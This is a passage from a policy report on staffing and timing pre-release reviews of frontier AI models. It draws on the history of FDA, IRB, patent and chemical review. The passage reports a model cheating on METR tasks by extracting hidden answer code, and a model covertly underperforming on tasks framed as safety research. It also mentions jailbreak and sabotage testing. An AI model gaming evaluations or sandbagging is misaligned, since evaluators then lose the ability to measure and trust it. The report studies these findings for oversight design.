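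Boards duplicated some of each other's work, because a trial at many hospitals could go before many boards. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials*, which proposed a single national board for large trials, warned that repetitive tasks were disillusioning members without making patients much safer. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required most of the American multi-site studies it funds to use a single board.

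Companies can also pay a commercial board. The inspectors found that commercial boards often finished a first review in just over a week, while university boards rarely took less than a month. But a commercial board depends on fees from the companies whose research it reviews, and a company can choose its board, as steamboat owners once chose their inspectors.

It is still hard to say whether any of these boards protects patients well. Twenty-five years after the Inspector General's report, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) still called on the government to examine their effectiveness.

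### How gene experiments became routine

NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, when biologists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some leading researchers had called for a pause on certain experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. The committee helped write NIH's 1976 guidelines, which sorted experiments by risk and set laboratory precautions for each level.

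Committees at each university handled ordinary experiments. The national committee met a few times a year to advise on unfamiliar ones, and the director of NIH made the final decision. The national committee's members were mostly scientists at first, but NIH later added more people from law, ethics and public life. As researchers gained experience without the accidents they had feared, NIH exempted most experiments from the rules or left them to the local committees. This was possible because the national committee could apply what it learned from each hard case to later ones.

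In the 1980s the members turned to gene therapy, which treats patients by changing the genes in their cells. They published a list of questions that researchers had to answer and discussed each proposed trial in public. The first approved treatment began in 1990. Within a few years there were many more trials, many of them similar, and the FDA also had to review them. In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee. After protests, NIH kept the committee but took away its role in approving trials, leaving the members to discuss new kinds of treatment.

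In 1999 an 18-year-old patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. NIH then discovered that researchers using the same type of virus to deliver genes had not promptly told the agency about most of the serious harms in their trials. The committee had been good at debating plans in public, but it could not check what happened afterwards. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials and gave it a broader role advising on new technologies.

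Part of this decline was a success, since the committee had helped make its reviews unnecessary. The rest happened because its reviews duplicated those of the FDA, which had full-time reviewers and the legal power to stop a trial.

### Which conditions matter most?

The clearest difference between the committees that coped and the boards that struggled is how much work reached the members, though the four bodies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition. Full-time staff helped by doing the analysis and, at the reactor committee, by identifying the cases that needed a meeting. Some small review boards had only one employee coordinating everything. More staff would have helped them, but 91 items would still have been too many for one meeting.

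A narrow question also helps. The reactor committee considered whether a design was safe enough, not whether the country needed it, and FDA advisers often answer yes-or-no questions. Review boards, by contrast, have to judge a study's risks, consent forms, advertisements and choice of patients. But the gene committee discussed ethics as well as safety and managed well enough while it had few cases, so part-time members may be able to handle a broad question if they have time for it. For an AI model, outside experts could judge whether it helps attackers with a particular kind of attack beyond what they already have, and leave the release decision to someone else.

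Fixed meeting dates help busy people keep the time free, but they make urgent cases wait. A reactor review takes long enough that a committee can schedule it around its regular meetings. But AI companies can finish two important models in the same fortnight, so a release review body would need either frequent meeting dates, which it could cancel if there was nothing to discuss, or a few experts on call.

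Setting aside dates helps little if members' employers don't release them from other work. The Inspector General found that cost-cutting at hospitals was pushing doctors to spend more time earning income and less on review boards. Paying members by the day, as the reactor committee does, might protect their time better, though none of the evidence here directly compares paid with unpaid members.

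Publishing members' reasons gives the members influence even when they can't block anything. The Fermi letter mattered much more after Murray read from it in Congress than it had inside the AEC. Some findings about AI models could help attackers, so the body might publish its conclusion and reasoning without the test details.

It also helps to have replacements for members with conflicts of interest. The FDA can bring in other specialists for a single meeting, which is easier in medicine than in a field where a few companies employ most of the experts. A release review body would therefore need more people on its list than it expects to use for any one model. (A later section deals with the conflict rules themselves.)

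### The case for part-timers and the case against

Part-time members can keep doing the research that makes them useful. This matters most in a field that changes quickly, where someone who left a laboratory three years ago may not know the latest methods. They can also risk annoying the agency, because their careers don't depend on it. In 1956, for example, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, the outsiders on its committee were more cautious about the Fermi reactor than its own staff. Part-time members are also cheap, because the government pays only for the days it uses them.

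Part-time service also makes review bodies slow and sometimes superficial, because members have to find a date when enough of them are free, and a member who has read only a summary can't easily spot what it leaves out. Members who are independent of the agency may still have ties to industry. The best outside expert on a drug may be someone its maker has paid, and the same will often be true of AI.

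The drawbacks of part-time membership are smallest when the expert members review few cases and staff have already done the testing, so the members only have to look for flaws in the results.

### Why busy officials are different

None of this shows that senior officials can review technology alongside their other duties. An outside expert's main job usually adds to the knowledge they bring to a review. A virologist's daily work, for example, makes them better at judging whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous. But a cabinet secretary learns little about the model from handling budgets, appointments and crises. The members of the 1790 patent board had some technical knowledge, but their main jobs left them too little time to use it.

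Officials bring authority, which expert members usually lack. The reactor committee could only advise by letter, while the AEC's commissioners could grant or refuse a permit. An official can likewise approve or block an AI model's release once someone else has tested the model and explained the results.

But an official's other duties can also bias the decision. The AEC's commissioners had time to consider the Fermi reactor because they worked full-time on atomic energy, but they were also responsible for making nuclear power succeed. Before the agency had decided whether to allow the reactor, Strauss had announced that he would attend the groundbreaking. An official who has to promote the AI industry, or wants a model for their own department, would face a similar conflict even with plenty of time to read the findings.

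## How many reviewers does a 30-day review need?

Outside experts and senior officials can judge a model well only if somebody has tested it first, so the size of the testing staff limits how many models a review body can handle. A rough calculation suggests one team fully reviewing ten models a year would take an average of 100 working days to finish each one, and two teams would take about 24. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 contain about 21 working days.

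### How often new models arrive

The number of new models depends heavily on what counts as a new model. LLM Gateway's *AI models released in 2026*, a list from a company that sells access to models, included 111 models from 18 providers by mid-August, but some only generate pictures or video. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* covers ten major labs and finds a release every four days. Many of these are small or cheap models that wouldn't need a full review.

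A stricter count includes only flagship or most capable new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. From April to September 2026, Anthropic released six of these, OpenAI three and Google one. Ten in six months is a pace of 20 a year, without counting Meta or xAI. The dates come from a list kept by the marketing company Evertune and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model.

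The ten releases were unevenly spaced. Three came out between April 7 and April 23, then none for five weeks. After another gap of more than five weeks in the summer, Anthropic released its new top model on September 1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Government cases overlapped too. *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026) reports that the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on July 1, so that case was still open when the limited release of GPT-5.6 began.

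### How long testers have had

Outside testers have often had between a few days and three weeks with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published figures up to April 2026. miclchen compiled it using an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table shows some of the figures.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
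| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

These cases may not be typical, because companies often don't say how long testers had. They also show only the time companies allowed, which may be less than the work needed. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods.

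Some results also need much more interpretation than others. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 when it discarded them, and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. It didn't consider any of these estimates robust, and relied partly on other scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

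Published accounts give less detail about how many people took part. Microsoft used more than 70 experts to attack GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and had far more staff than a small government office. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI used at least four outside organisations for GPT-6.2: SecureBio, Sequitur Research, AISI and the security firm Irregular.

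These figures exclude the time needed to build the tests. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in under five and a half hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some staff therefore have to keep building harder tests while others review models.

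### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a team needs an average of 20 working days per model, the minimum in the EU code. It can do 12.5 reviews in a year of 250 working days. Suppose also that ten models arrive each year, which is half the recent pace of flagship releases, so the body must already be giving some models a lighter check. The team's utilisation, the share of its capacity that its caseload uses, is 10 ÷ 12.5, or 80 percent.

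This seems to leave the team some slack, but models don't arrive exactly when it is free. A simple formula from the mathematics of queues gives the average time from submission to finish, W, in years:

W = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) = 1 ÷ (12.5 − 10) = 0.4

At 80 percent utilisation, an average of four other models are still unfinished when a new model arrives (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Those four take 80 working days and the new model's own review takes 20, so the new model waits an average of 100 working days for its result.

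The formula assumes that models arrive at random, that the team handles them one at a time in order, and that review lengths vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 20 days, the average would fall to 60 working days, still nearly three times the window.

Adding a second team doubles capacity but cuts the average by much more than half. If both teams take the next model from the same queue, utilisation is 40 percent and the average is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.4²), or about 24 working days. This requires each team to be able to review any model. If each team handled only half the companies, the average would be 33 days.

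Even 24 days is slightly too long for the 30-day window, and an average doesn't show how many reviews are late. The May 2026 draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The next table applies the example to all three periods.

| Window | Working days | Late with one team | Late with two pooled teams |
|---|---|---|---|
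| 14 days, sought by some in industry | 10 | 90% | 67% |
| 30 days, in the signed order | 21 | 81% | 43% |
| 90 days, in the May draft | 64 | 53% | 6% |

Even with enough teams to eliminate the wait, about 35 percent of reviews would miss the 30-day window because the review itself would take more than 21 working days. Shorter reviews would make a large difference. If reviews averaged 10 working days instead of 20, one team could finish them in an average of 17 working days, including the wait.

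### From teams to people

Suppose each team has eight people, two each for cyber risks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, and the model's safeguards. Twenty days of their work comes to 1,280 hours, close to the 1,200 hours that the FDA's stricter medical device review took. Two teams would need 16 reviewers, who would cost $4 million a year at $250,000 each. CAISI's regular budget of $10 million could cover that if CAISI had no other work and needed little computing.

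If all 20 flagship models a year needed a full review, two pooled teams would take an average of 56 working days for each and three would take about 24. Three teams would need 24 reviewers, plus managers and people to build the tests. A body that expects its reviewers to do those jobs too will fall behind quickly. In the one-team example, if the team spent one day in five building tests, its capacity would fall to ten reviews a year, the same as the number arriving, and the backlog would grow without limit.

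A review body needs even more spare capacity when releases are bunched together. If two models reach an idle team on the same day, the team finishes one after 20 working days and the other after 40, so the second misses the 30-day window. If the ten models always came in pairs, the average turnaround with one team would rise from 100 working days to 150. Two idle teams could review a pair without delay, but not four models that arrived in the same week.

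The estimate is therefore sensitive to guesses about team size and review length. Its most useful result is that a team whose calendar is nearly full can't meet a short deadline, so a body that wants quick reviews has to pay reviewers for some weeks when they have no model to review. They could build tests in those weeks.

### One day in five

Part-time testers would struggle to finish within 30 days even without a queue. A task that needs 20 full days from one specialist would just fit into the window, but it takes 100 working days, or 20 weeks, if that person works on it one day in five.

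Five such specialists could provide 20 days of work in four weeks, but only if the task divides neatly among them. If each spends one extra day learning the tools and the model, the total rises to 25 days and the work takes five weeks. They would also have to share their findings with each other on days they weren't working.

A reviewer who works one day a week has about four working days in a 30-day review. That is enough time to read the testers' findings, ask for another experiment and write an opinion. Part-time committees have generally done this kind of work well.

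### Triage and reuse

A small staff can save the most time by skipping full reviews of models that have changed little. If 10 of the 20 models reviewed each year got a full 20-day review and the other 10 got a three-day check, the work would fall from 400 team-days a year to 230. Two teams have 500 team-days a year, so their utilisation would fall from 80 percent to 46 percent.

Companies already group related models similarly. Anthropic described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in one safety report because they are two configurations of the same model. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the GPT-6 Astra report as an appendix. Grouping also reduces the time spent reading, which is substantial. The Fable 5 report is 319 pages long, and thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* of skipping the parts that had changed little since earlier models.

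A model's version number is a poor guide to whether a quick check is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a minor update, but it was OpenAI's first release to reach the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI. A short set of automated tests would be a better way to decide, although it could still miss a dangerous model.

Reviewers can reuse tests from earlier reviews more safely than they can reuse the conclusions. AISI used some of the same methods to detect sabotage in three Anthropic models, including an early copy of Opus 4.5. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing. Reusing attacks takes less time than inventing new ones and shows whether a known weakness has come back.

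Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two sets of tests for hidden malicious instructions because recent models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It also warned that scores in older reports are generally not comparable with new ones, since the questions and grading change.

### Starting earlier and sharing the work

If a team can do 12 of its 20 days of testing before the company formally submits a model, only eight days have to fit within the 30-day review. METR received an early version of GPT-5 four weeks before release and gave OpenAI preliminary results six days before release. Early results also give the company time to fix the problems testers find. But the team still has to do 20 days of work, so early access doesn't reduce its utilisation.

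The early version can also differ from the one the company releases. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that AISI later found a substantial gap between the abilities of the early Mythos Preview it had tested and those of the final version. Testers therefore need to reserve a few days to repeat the most important tests on the finished model. Development may also leave little time for early testing. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* asserts that a successor, version 6.1, already existed when the commentary was written and could be trained largely within a week.

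Countries could each use fewer staff by dividing the tests among themselves. AISI and CAISI both examined Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before release. If one had run the cyber tests and the other the biological ones, each could have spent its few days on half the subject areas.

Some duplicate testing is worth keeping. Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, whereas SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. A review body that had relied on only one of these results would have been more confident than the evidence justified. It would make sense to divide routine tests among reviewers and duplicate those most likely to affect the decision.

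Sharing also depends on each country getting access to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had been allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though access was otherwise limited to selected American organisations. If CAISI had cut its own cyber team because Britain had one, it would have had no British pre-release results for Mythos 5.1 to use.

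### Can AI models do some of the reviewing?

AI can already do part of the testing. OpenAI used automated attackers to look for new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and the best methods worked well. The agents could measure their progress because there were public tests for all ten.

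Reviewers also have to judge whether an experiment is worth doing, which is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores.

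The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and other experienced researchers would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time. Most models scored close to 50 percent. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

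Baig and colleagues found some reasons for the low scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs that shared a question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. A review body could correct for such biases, for example by showing the model each pair in both orders.

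*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. They had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores and another four for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

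The test also doesn't cover the work of a release review, such as spotting a flaw in an experiment's logs or deciding whether a finding justifies a delay. A model might score poorly on TASTE and still be useful for finding mistakes, or score well and miss a dangerous ability. For now, the results support letting AI run tests and draft reports while people choose the tests and interpret the findings.

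Reviewers would also have to check that the AI is performing as well as it can. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports OpenAI's finding that the model completed about 10 percent of hidden checklist items when a coding task was presented as safety research, compared with 16 percent when a matching task was presented as capabilities research.

### Limiting what comes in

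A body that still can't keep up can limit its intake, for example by allowing each company a fixed number of full reviews a year. A limit per company controls the total only if the number of applicants can't grow quickly, and frontier AI has few developers. Two full reviews a year for each of the five large American companies would cap the total at ten. The companies would have to choose which models to submit, and they might submit several models as one. Under the voluntary American system, a company that had used both its reviews could release its next model without one.

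## Does giving reviewers more time or more colleagues improve decisions?

Adding reviewers speeds up decisions but doesn't necessarily improve them. The best evidence on speed and quality comes from drug and patent review. After drug companies began paying for more reviewers in 1992, the FDA's typical approval time fell by about half. Patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though this evidence is weaker. None of these studies directly measures whether a safety regulator with more staff makes fewer mistakes.

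### What drug companies paid for

*PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, Woodcock and Junod's insider history of the user fees, describes how the drug review process went unmanaged before 1992. A review division could take years to get to an application, start on it, and then set it aside while another group finished its part. Companies knew this and filed unfinished applications, sometimes with blank pages for studies still under way.

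The drug industry had opposed fees for decades. Its trade association accepted them in 1992 on condition that the money supplemented the FDA's regular budget and paid only for reviewing drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines). Companies also stood to gain, because approving a drug one month sooner saved them more than the fee.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company paid $100,000 in the first year for an application with clinical data, plus $36,080 a year for each factory and $6,000 for each product on sale (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, 2004). By 2004 the application fee was $573,500. Applications, factories and products were each meant to bring in about a third of the fee revenue, so that a year with few applications wouldn't leave the budget far short.

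In return, the FDA agreed to answer applications for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant advance, within six months and applications for standard drugs within 12. A 1997 renewal of the law cut the standard deadline to ten months. The share the FDA had to answer on time started low, at 70 percent of 1995 applications and 80 percent of 1996 applications, and rose to 90 percent by 1997. Woodcock and Junod admit that the agency had met the first year's target before the law began. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for salaries.

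GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) gives the official figures for what happened next.

| | Before or early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and biologic review staff (full-time equivalents) | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| All other FDA staff | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |

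The fall for priority drugs may be smaller than this. The FDA gives a 1993 median of only 13.2 months, though that figure also covers biologics.

The second row of the table shows a drawback. The law let the FDA collect fees only if it kept up its own spending on drug review, and Congress didn't fully fund staff pay rises. So the agency cut other work, such as inspecting medical device factories. Until 2002, it also couldn't spend the fees on extra safety monitoring of drugs already on sale, which it later wanted to do.

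The new reviewers took about two years to become productive, and then companies began hiring them away, sometimes for double the pay. From 1998 to 2000, the FDA lost an average of 10.5 percent of its medical officers a year, compared with 4.7 percent at the National Institutes of Health. For mathematical statisticians, the rates were 14.1 percent at the FDA and 3.7 percent at the NIH.

The 1997 renewal also gave the remaining staff more work, because under it the FDA promised companies prompt meetings during drug development. Reviewers told GAO that a meeting with every discipline present took between 125 and 545 staff hours, mostly for preparation. The FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings of various sizes in 2001. Reviewers skipped some training to keep up, and those working on biologics averaged 12 days of training a year instead of the recommended 20.

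### Was it the staff or the deadlines?

FDA drug approval times were already falling before the 1992 user-fee law, so comparing times before and after it overstates the law's effect. Berndt and colleagues used 662 approvals from 1979 onwards to estimate what would have happened without the law, allowing for the type of drug and its priority. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They would have reached 20.4 months on the old trend, so the law accounts for about six months of the ten-month drop, mostly in its first five years.

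The comparison's main weakness is its assumption that the old trend would have continued. One of the researchers, Tomas Philipson, was also on leave at the FDA as an adviser to its commissioner. Because the money and the deadlines were introduced together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) looked at staffing separately. It covered 843 applications going back to 1977, so it could use changes in staff numbers from long before companies paid fees. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff, and the amount of money seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

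The size of this effect is uncertain. In the output behind the study, which Carpenter published in *Commands and Estimates*, the saving ranges from about 2.4 to 6 months per hundred extra staff, depending on the statistical model. The saving must also shrink as more staff are added, because at a constant 3.3 months per hundred, a thousand extra people would cut 33 months from a review, more than the whole 27-month median in 1993.

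Carpenter also cautions that this wasn't an experiment, and that other things changed at the FDA in the same years. For example, Woodcock and Junod mention that one office had two computers for 66 people in 1989, and that fee money later put a computer on every desk. The FDA also appointed project managers to keep each review moving. These changes, rather than staffing, may account for some of the time saved in the study.

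The deadlines had a clearer effect. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review, controlling for the number of staff.

Before 1992, approvals did not cluster at six, ten or twelve months. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, their approval rate in the sixth month was eight times that in the fourth, and it fell steeply by the eighth. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under a twelve-month deadline and moved to the tenth when the deadline changed to ten months, a shift that extra staff can't explain.

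Deadlines also changed the kind of answer companies received. A letter listing an application's faults counted as an answer, so the FDA could meet its target without making a final decision. The share of successful standard applications approved in the first round of review fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median approval time rose from 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2000, even though the agency was generally meeting its deadlines. An AI review body with a 30-day limit could likewise meet every deadline while developers waited through several rounds, so it should also publish how long it takes to reach a final decision.

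### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. (For rare events, an odds ratio is close to how many times likelier the event is.) We would not expect this difference if reviewers had finished their work and were only waiting to sign. FDA staff disputed the findings in a reply the same year.

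The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison over a longer period, with 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It controlled for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and whether it had priority status. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning. They also had more safety alerts.

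Both ratios are imprecise because the events are rare. The published standard errors imply that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and from about 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings. The study is therefore better evidence that a link exists than of how strong it is.

The FDA also didn't choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. Reviewers might finish the easy cases early and leave the troublesome drugs until last, and those drugs would have had more problems however long the review took. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the result held. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because reviewers may notice warning signs that never appear in the data.

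The most likely explanation is that reviewers rushed the last steps. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they hurried to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Doctors learn about a drug's risks from these labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. It is less clear whether this was especially true of drugs approved right at the deadline, because the link was statistically significant in only one of two models.

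Drugs as a whole didn't become clearly more dangerous after 1992. GAO found that the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 193 new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992, or 3.1 percent, and 9 of the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000, or 3.5 percent. Over four-year periods, the rate rose more sharply, from 1.6 percent for 1993–96 to 5.3 percent for 1997–2000. But the FDA objected that a handful of withdrawals can swing such figures, and the rate for 1985–88, before the fees, was 4.4 percent. A later study cited in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval* (Wolfe, 2014) did find more boxed warnings and withdrawals after the law, though better detection of side effects could account for part of that increase.

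### Patent examiners before and after promotion

Patent examination provides a cleaner test of how time affects reviewers' decisions. The Patent Office expects examiners to finish each application in a set number of hours, which depends on the technology and the examiner's grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15 percent, so an examiner near the top grade gets about half as long as a beginner for the same kind of application.

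Frakes and Wasserman used this as a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition much as a laboratory experiment would. They followed individual examiners through their promotions, using data on more than a million applications from the 2000s and early 2010s. Comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion rules out differences between strict and lenient examiners as an explanation. Experience builds up gradually, but the hours allowed per application drop on the day of promotion, so a sudden change in behaviour then is probably due to the reduced hours.

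After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the objections that take longest to write, and granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner a beginner's hours would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth. The extra patents seemed weaker than average, judging partly by how the European and Japanese patent offices had treated the same inventions.

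A promotion can also bring less supervision, which might make examiners more lenient regardless of how much time they have. But examiners can sign off their own decisions only in the senior grades, and the grant rate rose with earlier promotions too. This rise in the grant rate is the strongest evidence that reviewers with less time make worse decisions. Where the applicant has to prove its case, as with drugs, rushed reviewers may refuse too many applications instead.

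### New chemicals after 2016

In 2016 Congress gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) more work reviewing new chemicals without enough people to do it. Previously, companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical and could go ahead after 90 days if the agency did nothing. The 2016 law required the EPA to make a finding on the risk of every new chemical before production could start, but left the 90-day period unchanged. If the agency is late, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding, as drug companies have had to since 1962.

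GAO found in its 2023 report *EPA Chemical Reviews* that, since 2017, the EPA had typically completed fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days. GAO thought gaps in workforce planning had contributed. The agency hadn't worked out well enough which skills it needed and how to recruit people who had them.

This evidence comes from one agency with no comparison group, and Congress changed the standard of review at the same time as the workload, so nobody can say how many extra staff would have cleared the delays. But the reviews still ran late despite the refund. A penalty can speed up an agency that already has the money to hire people, as it did at the FDA, but it can't supply toxicologists to an agency that is short of them.

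### Do fees make the regulator serve the industry?

Senator Ted Kennedy at first opposed drug user fees because he feared they would make the FDA beholden to the drug industry. Public Citizen's *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* makes the same objection, calling the fees a "massive conflict of interest". In 1998 Public Citizen, a consumer group, surveyed FDA physicians and counted 27 drugs that had been approved in the previous three years over the objections of the physicians reviewing them. The survey shows that managers overruled reviewers, but not that they did so because of the fees, and some of those decisions may have been right.

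Companies pressed reviewers long before the FDA charged fees to review new drugs. Merrell, for example, lobbied Frances Kelsey for over a year. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, looked for signs of industry influence in 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. But they concluded that big companies got faster approvals mainly because the FDA knew them from earlier applications and favoured the first drugs for a disease. Their results concern speed, however, and a regulator could treat every company equally and still be too lenient with all of them.

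The drug fees avoid the main fault of the 1838 steamboat fees, because a company can't choose its reviewer. The company also pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug.

The industry has more influence when the law comes up for renewal every five years, because the FDA negotiates its next set of deadlines and promises with the companies, and its staff's salaries depend on reaching a deal. The watchdog group POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached* counts 70 closed meetings between September 2015 and January 2016. By then, drug makers provided almost three-quarters of the money for overseeing prescription drugs. The current law runs through fiscal year 2027. So the fees probably give companies more say over how fast the FDA works than over any single drug, but the studies of deadlines suggest that speed can affect safety.

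Supporters of the fees reply that slow reviews also kill people. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to count than patients harmed by a bad one, so people tend to blame an agency only for approving bad drugs. In the 1980s AIDS activists drew attention to deaths from delay by protesting outside the FDA with tombstones. Kennedy later changed his mind, partly because he came to believe that delays harmed patients.

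Philipson and other economists tried to compare the two harms in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved under the law and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. If these figures are even roughly right, the fees did more good than harm. But withdrawn drugs account for only part of the harm that hasty approvals could cause, and the estimate of benefits depends on how much the new drugs improved on the old ones.

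Fees aren't the only way to get that speed. If the amount of money matters more than its source, as the 2003 study suggests, taxes could have paid for the same staff. When several former FDA commissioners were asked at a 2007 workshop, all said they would prefer money from Congress to an equal sum from fees. But Congress hadn't offered that money, so the realistic alternative to fees in 1992 was a slow and underfunded agency.

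### What carries over to AI review?

Large AI developers could easily afford fees that cover the cost of reviewing their models. The 16 reviewers in the earlier worked example would cost $4 million a year, or $800,000 for each of the five large American developers. Dependence on the companies paying the fees would be a bigger problem than at the FDA, which collects from many companies. Each of the five developers would supply a fifth of the budget, and under a voluntary system any of them could stop paying. A compulsory annual charge would be safer than a fee per model, and it would bring in steadier income. The FDA received fewer applications than it expected between 1998 and 2002, and collected $57 million less than planned.

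The FDA's experience also suggests that a review body should hire well before its work begins. If AI reviewers took two years to become productive, as drug reviewers did, a body that began recruiting when a law took effect would be short of productive reviewers for its first two years. It would then have to keep those reviewers from leaving for AI companies, which would be harder than keeping drug reviewers from leaving for drug companies.

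Extra time may help AI reviewers less than it helps patent examiners. An examiner with five more hours can search more earlier patents, and a drug reviewer can ask for a standard kind of clinical trial. AI reviewers have no settled standard for how much help to an attacker is too much, and their tests go out of date within months, so they could spend the extra hours running more of the wrong tests. Some of the time would be better spent developing the standards.

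It will also be hard to tell whether AI reviewers are making good decisions. Frakes and Wasserman had more than a million applications to study. Carpenter and colleagues had 337 drugs, and still couldn't say whether those approved near a deadline were slightly more likely to be withdrawn or many times more likely. At 20 flagship models a year, an AI review body would need about 17 years to collect 337 cases, and by then it could learn little about current models from the early ones.

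The effect of deadlines seems most likely to carry over to AI review, because it depends on how people behave when time runs out rather than on what they are reviewing. Hurried reviewers tend to choose whatever closes the case with the least work. For a patent examiner, that means granting the patent, and for the FDA it often meant sending a letter asking for more information. Executive Order 14409 sets no rule for what happens after 30 days, so the least work for an American AI reviewer would be to let the time run out. The review body could at least record how many of its findings it reached in the last few days of a review, and check whether the models involved caused more trouble later.

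## Can companies or private auditors do the reviewing?

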